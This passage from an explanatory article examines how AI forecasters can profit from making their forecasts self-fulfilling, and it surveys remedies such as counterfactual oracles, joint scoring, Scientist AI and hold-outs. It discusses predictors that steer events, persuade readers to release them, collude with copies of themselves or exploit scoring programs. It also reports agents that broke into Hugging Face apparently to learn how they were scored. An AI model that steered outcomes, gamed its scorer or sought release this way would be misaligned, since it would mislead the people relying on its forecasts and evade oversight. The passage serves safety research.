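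Better forecasts attract more readers, and forecasts that more people act on have more influence. If developers train the system only on settled questions, it gets no reward for steering outcomes, however influential its forecasts become. But letting it learn by trial and error from its published forecasts can reward steering. This method is tempting because the answers to live questions do not exist yet and so cannot leak.

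The results about honest forecasts assume that a forecaster influences events only through what it announces. A system with tools to send messages, run programs or place orders may be able to cause an event directly. Suppose it gives an event a 70% chance. Under the quadratic rule, it expects a score of 0.79 for forecasting 70%. If it can make the event certain and forecasts 100%, it scores 1. The gain of 0.21 is more than twenty times what the coin's forecaster gains by exaggerating. Every forecast it makes this way is accurate, so a scoring rule that keeps forecasts honest does not prevent this kind of influence.

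A system with tools may also act on the scoring process. The evaluation organisation METR investigated OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

Trading profit can reward influence more than a quadratic score does, because the score cannot exceed 1 while profit grows with the number of contracts held. A system that both publishes forecasts and trades could buy contracts and then announce a high probability. If other traders responded by raising the price, the system could sell at a profit even if its forecast did not affect the event.

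Training a trading system on recorded prices, like training on a fixed archive, doesn't reward influence, because the system's orders cannot change prices that are already on record. But the system also doesn't learn how its own orders affect the market, so its profits in real trading may be lower than in training. A developer can fix that by training on live profits, but then training can reinforce any profitable way of moving the market or the event.

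## Ways to remove the incentive

Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the reward for steering or limit what a forecasting system can do to earn it.

| Proposal | What changes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The system earns a score only when nobody reads its answer | A simulation with 26 invented companies |
| Short list of answers | The system can give only answers that people approved in advance | Argument only |
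| Training towards a stable model | Training gives no credit for influence | Theorems, simulations and everyday retraining |
| Conditional forecasts | The system forecasts what would follow from each option | Theorems, and long use in climate science |
| Joint scoring | A system's score is its lead over a rival | A proof and a simulation with eight options |
| Scientist AI | The system never learns from the effects of its answers, and a separate program decides what to publish | Mathematical argument |
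| Hold-outs | An institution handles some cases without a forecast | An unplanned version in one American police force |

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only on the rare occasions when no one sees its answer. They assumed a worst case in which the system is extremely intelligent, some message would persuade its readers to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward.

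Suppose the newspaper with the bank-run forecaster adopts this design with a 1% erasure rate. Each day, after the system makes a forecast, a random draw determines whether the newspaper prints it. On 99% of days, the newspaper switches the system off with a reward of zero and then prints the forecast. On the other 1%, nobody ever sees the forecast, and a program scores it by the quadratic rule once it is clear whether a run happened.

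As before, let the chance of a run be 20% when the newspaper prints nothing. The expected score for a forecast of p is then

0.01 × [0.84 − (p − 0.2)²].

The best forecast is 20%, which scores 0.0084 on average. A forecast of 100% would cause a run on most of the days the newspaper printed it, but the system scores nothing on those days. On days when the forecast is hidden, it is far from the truth, so its expected score is only 0.0020. The system would also gain nothing from a message that persuaded readers to release it.

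But the newspaper then gets a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Printing 20% still lowers the true chance to about 16%, so the printed number is about four points too high.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned between 0 and 25 if nobody saw the prediction. If the prediction became public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained network predicted 6, and the company then earned 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true after publication. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones, where the formula implies an average squared error of about 19.

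For some purposes the hidden-world forecast is the right one. A regulator who asks about the risk of a bank run wants to know what will happen if nobody intervenes, so that she can prevent the run. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) likewise notes that people who ask an oracle about future dangers hope its predictions will prove self-negating.

The forecast is useless when its readers need to know what will happen after everyone has read it, as drivers do when a navigation service tells them all that a road is clear. The design also fails for questions about actions people would take only on the system's advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of a medical treatment. If doctors would never try it without a recommendation, then on days when the answer is hidden there are no patient outcomes to score it against, so the hospital would have to test the treatment on those days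 anyway.

The newspaper also has to make sure that hiding a forecast doesn't itself change how readers behave. If they expect a forecast every morning, a missing one could alarm them, and the system would learn to predict how people behave when a forecast is missing. The newspaper also has to protect the scoring program, because the program still receives hidden forecasts, and one that exploited a fault in it could score well without being accurate.

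### Several oracles, and rare events

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against replacing a hidden forecast with another system's answer to the same question. If the newspaper prints a replacement forecast of 20%, the chance of a run on the hidden days is about 16%, so the original system does best by forecasting 16%. Its answers would no longer describe what happens when no forecast is printed.

Systems that act together cause a worse problem. Suppose the *Gazette* and the *Herald* each run a counterfactual oracle, with separate random draws. On a day when the *Gazette* hides its forecast, the *Herald* almost always prints one, which affects the outcome that the *Gazette*'s system is scored on. A system that maximises only its own score has no reason to influence the other's outcome. But two copies of one system, or two systems that share their rewards, could both forecast 100%. If readers respond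 to a single printed forecast as they did before, the hidden forecast then scores 0.946 on average, compared with about 0.87 if both had forecast 20%. The newspapers could prevent this by hiding both forecasts on the same days, but everyone who publishes such forecasts would have to cooperate.

The system learns slowly about rare events under this scheme. If a financial crisis occurs once in 50 years and the erasure rate is 1%, the system will have a hidden forecast during a crisis once in 5,000 years on average. A developer can first train the system on past crises, but that doesn't test whether it is right about new kinds of crisis. Asking about many similar cases provides more feedback. If a thousand small banks each have a 2% chance of failing in a year, and a separate draw determines whether each bank's forecast is hidden, the system would get one scored failure about every five years.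 Raising the erasure rate also provides more feedback but leaves more banks without a public warning.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle for which the erasure happens only in the world model it uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. The weakness is that real outcomes never test the oracle's model of a world without its answers.

### A short list of permitted answers

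Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers its owners have judged safe. For example, it might name the share on a list that it expects to do best next week, and receive a score from 0 if that share does worst to 1 if it does best. People read every answer, so every forecast can be used. The owners must score each answer before asking the next question, or the system could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

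The same danger arises with several systems. Suppose the owners think any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask two systems for five bits each. This is safe if they can check one half of the answer before asking for the other. Otherwise the two systems could each supply half of a dangerous message.

A short list of allowed answers prevents elaborate manipulation, such as the profit forecast that spelled out SUPERINT, but it doesn't remove the incentive to steer. If the newspaper's system could only say "run" or "no run", treated as forecasts of 100% and 0%, its average score would be 0.946 for "run" and 0.919 for "no run", so it would still choose the answer that causes the bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this limit and advise owners not to ask questions where naming an unlikely possibility makes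 it likely. The safe questions are those for which the best answer is the same whether or not the system gives any answer.

### Training towards stable models

A developer can also leave the answers unchanged and use a stop-gradient to train towards a stable model. The newspaper's system would then score 0.910 instead of 0.946, and its forecasts would be correct.

However, this method does not favour the harmless forecast. Whether the newspaper's system settles at 10% or 90% still depends on where it starts. Hudson adds that a stop-gradient cannot prevent a system from learning to search possible answers for the one that scores best, or stop economic competition from favouring systems that steer outcomes.

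### Asking what would happen under each option

A forecaster can avoid some of the difficulty by making conditional forecasts, which predict the outcome under each of several scenarios. Climate scientists predict temperatures for different levels of future pollution, so a government that cuts emissions after reading their report doesn't make any of the forecasts wrong. Boeken and colleagues use this example to explain why conditional forecasts can be correct when a single forecast cannot.

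The same approach could work for an AI model trained to predict text or events. Instead of asking whether there will be a run, the newspaper could ask for the chance of a run if nobody reads the answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests a way to check whether a model steers events. Testers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They repeat the question after saying they will ignore the answer. If the model names simpler experiments when told they will follow its prediction, it may be choosing what is easiest to predict.

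Conditioning also fails if the condition contradicts everything in the model's data, because its probability is then zero and the rules of probability allow any forecast. The options also have to be detailed enough that the forecast can't influence what happens within each one. Hudson gives the example of someone who asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. The predictor could still influence which dish he orders, for instance by forecasting a poor meal so that he orders something cheap.

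### Making predictors compete

Conditional forecasts also create the conflict of interest that the adviser with two projects had. Hudson illustrates it with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the hospital keeps retraining a model that makes one forecast for each patient, the forecast alternates between 90% and 20%, and the care alternates with it. A model that chose the best-scoring forecast would predict 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger extra care, so 90% of these patients would die and the average squared loss would be 0.13. Any higher forecast would trigger extra care and reduce deaths to 20%, but it would raise the loss to at least 0.41.

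Suppose the hospital instead asks for two forecasts of a patient's risk of death, one with extra care and one without. If the predictor honestly forecasts 20% and 90%, the hospital gives the care and the predictor's loss is 0.16. If it forecasts 95% and 90%, the hospital withholds the care and the loss is only 0.09, because the outcome is easier to predict without the care than with it. The false 95% forecast doesn't add to the loss, because the hospital never gives the care that would test it.

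Hudson's solution, joint scoring, uses at least two predictors and scores each by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. For each option, the hospital uses the most favourable forecast, then takes the option that looks best. Suppose one predictor falsely forecasts that 95% of patients would die with extra care, while the other honestly forecasts 20%. The hospital uses the 20% forecast and gives the care. The dishonest predictor's loss is about 0.72 and the honest one's is 0.16, so they score −0.56 and +0.56 respectively.

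If both predictors gave the same false forecast about the care, the hospital would withhold it, both would correctly predict 90% deaths, and both would score zero. Either could then gain 0.56 by forecasting accurately what the care would do. If one predictor falsely forecast that only 10% would die without extra care, the hospital would believe it, but the predictor would lose to a rival that forecast 90%. A predictor no longer gains by making deaths more predictable, because that raises both predictors' accuracy equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

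Hudson proves that the best option is chosen in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing its own forecasts. The predictors are then honest about the chosen option and have nothing to gain by lying about the others. The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and that the underlying scoring rule is strictly proper and treats all outcomes alike. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum comparison works. Such honesty is therefore unlikely to arise by accident in systems that developers score separately.

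The incentive can return if the predictors don't have equal knowledge. Suppose the hospital's other predictor knows nothing and forecasts 50% for everything, so its loss is always 0.25. The informed predictor would be ahead by 0.16 if the hospital withheld the care and by 0.09 if the hospital provided it, so it would again do better if the patients died. Hudson treats the case of unequal information as unsolved.

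A decision maker who dislikes ignoring the less favourable forecasts can average the forecasts instead, provided there are exactly two predictors and the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. A hospital that wants honest forecasts about several options, not just the best, can choose at random among those it finds acceptable. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this never requires it to risk a terrible option. Instead of comparing every pair of options, the hospital could find the best of a thousand in about ten comparisons by repeatedly splitting them in half.

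### Testing joint scoring

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually took the action that looked best according to the forecasts. The training deliberately credited the networks for their influence on that choice, which is the opposite of what a stop-gradient does.

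Without joint scoring, the networks became the most accurate about the action taken, because they pushed the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved early on but then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Networks with joint scoring kept getting more accurate, and the decision maker did better. The differences were statistically significant.

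Another experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Removing the credit for influence reduced the steering, and joint scoring against an identical copy worked about as well. Joint scoring between two slightly different versions of the network reduced the steering faster and further. But the outcomes came from a randomly generated network and the decision maker was a formula, so the experiments don't show how the method would work with language models that forecast real events.

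Under joint scoring, predictors can't raise their combined score by colluding, because their scores always add up to zero. In the preprint of the same work, Hudson proves that groups of predictors who coordinate to raise their scores can't overturn the result when the decision maker averages the forecasts. But two predictors with a goal outside the scoring, such as getting the patients' beds emptied, could agree to give the same false forecast and each still score zero. Only the chance to win points by breaking the agreement would discourage them. Two copies of one system may not break it, since each can expect the other to answer as it does. In training, the developer can address this by holding the rival's forecast fixed while updating the system, as Hudson does.

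Joint scoring also fails if a predictor can act on events directly, because it would then gain by causing an outcome that it forecast and its rival did not.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious design, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in it. They acknowledge that such a system might still have several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from.

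The system in the 2025 proposal trains on a fixed set of data, so its answers can't affect its training. It has no memory between questions. It aims for the one probability that follows from its data and starting assumptions, so it has no choice between equally good answers. Users can ask how likely an event would be if nobody read the answer, and a second copy of the system can estimate whether showing them the answer would do harm.

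*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the design further. When a text makes a claim, the system's data record only that somebody made it, and the system has to estimate separately whether it is true. This should stop the system from simply imitating people's writing, including their goals. Developers may not use results after release to update the system or to choose between versions of it, but they may add those results to the data for a later system.

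The 2026 design treats a published forecast as an action whose effects the system can predict, and no longer relies on there being only one self-fulfilling forecast. The newspaper would ask the system how likely a run is if it prints 5%, if it prints 10%, and so on. Each question has one answer, and nothing rewards the system for making any of the forecasts come true. An ordinary computer program, which people can read and check, then finds the forecasts that would prove correct (10%, 60% and 90%) and chooses among them by a written rule, such as preferring the safest. If no forecast would prove correct, the program can pick one that comes close. A further check withholds the forecast if printing it would raise the chance of harm too much compared with printing nothing.

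A person now writes the rule that decides which future the newspaper brings about. In Demski's story about the Predict-O-Matic, the founder refused to write such a rule. The problem remains, because someone still has to choose the future, but a written rule is easier to criticise than a preference hidden in a neural network.

Bengio and colleagues support the design with a theorem that groups possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. If at most one in a billion predictors in any group were dangerous and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that the share is tiny because a serious catastrophe would take many coordinated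 errors, and that training won't increase it much because nothing in the training rewards those errors. They base both arguments on how neural networks learn rather than on measurements.

Sceptics can object that selecting for systems that behave like neutral predictors would also select for agents that imitate them. Bengio and colleagues consider a version of this objection, in which an optimiser with its own goal develops inside the network. They reply that it would have to reveal itself in the system's written explanations or keep up a consistent pattern of errors, which training penalises. They concede that the system might hold beliefs it can't put into words, which its explanations wouldn't reveal. Their guarantee covers a single predictor, but not several that interact, people who misuse honest forecasts, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. They also specify what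 data preparation must achieve, but don't give a finished method for it.

*AI Safety* (2026), which supports the approach, describes how such a predictor could supervise other systems. If an AI agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the consequences, and a separate layer would block the patch if the risk exceeded a limit. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one safeguard that must be combined with others.

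### What institutions can do

The cheapest measure a bank, school or police force can take without waiting for a new kind of AI is to record every forecast before the outcome is known, along with who saw it and what they did. This doesn't remove the incentive, but it lets an outsider investigate whether forecasts changed outcomes. Wisconsin's dropout warnings lacked these records. Keeping such records would also help later generations of a Scientist AI, whose data would otherwise mix the effects of earlier forecasts with everything else.

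A hold-out goes further by choosing some cases at random and handling them without a forecast. This applies the idea of the counterfactual oracle to individual people. In the hospital example, forecasts led doctors to withdraw intensive treatment from 500 patients, whose death rate rose from 40% to 70%. If the doctors had treated a random 50 of them without seeing a forecast, about 20 of those 50 would have died, compared with 35 of every 50 among the others, and the difference would have exposed the harm. A new model fitted only to the held-out patients would also have forecast a death rate near 40%, because the old forecasts had not affected their treatment.

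The weaker the influence, the larger the hold-out needs to be. If a school's help cuts a pupil's risk of dropping out from 40% to 25%, a hold-out of 100 pupils will usually reveal it. A bank would need roughly 19,000 borrowers in each group to detect the effect of interest rates in the Mexican trial, where a forecast ten points too high would raise defaults by about 0.8 points.

Withholding a useful forecast does harm. About 15 of those 100 pupils would drop out because nobody warned their school. A school that can't help everyone could avoid most of this harm by giving its last places to pupils chosen at random from those with similar risks. A lender has to charge held-out borrowers something, so it would compare forecast-based prices with a standard price. A hold-out is impossible for a forecast that everyone sees. The newspaper can't keep its forecast from a random tenth of depositors,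 and those who didn't read it would still see the queue outside the bank.

The police force that Jabri studied came close to running a hold-out when PredPol kept calculating its old map without showing it to officers. But the change happened on one date instead of at random, so other changes around then could have affected the comparison. The experiments with search results, patrol maps and interest rates described earlier did randomise, which shows that companies and police forces can do it. They measured the influence of rankings, patrols and prices, but did not test whether a hold-out stops a forecaster from steering.

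Finally, an institution or regulator can limit how many people's behaviour any one predictor affects. This lowers the predictor's performative power, and so the most it can gain by steering. Dividing the work among several firms does this, as in the coin example, but only if the firms make their predictions separately. If ten lenders buy their forecasts from the same supplier, and the supplier trains its model on the results of all ten, the supplier has the same incentive to steer as a single lender that serves the whole market.
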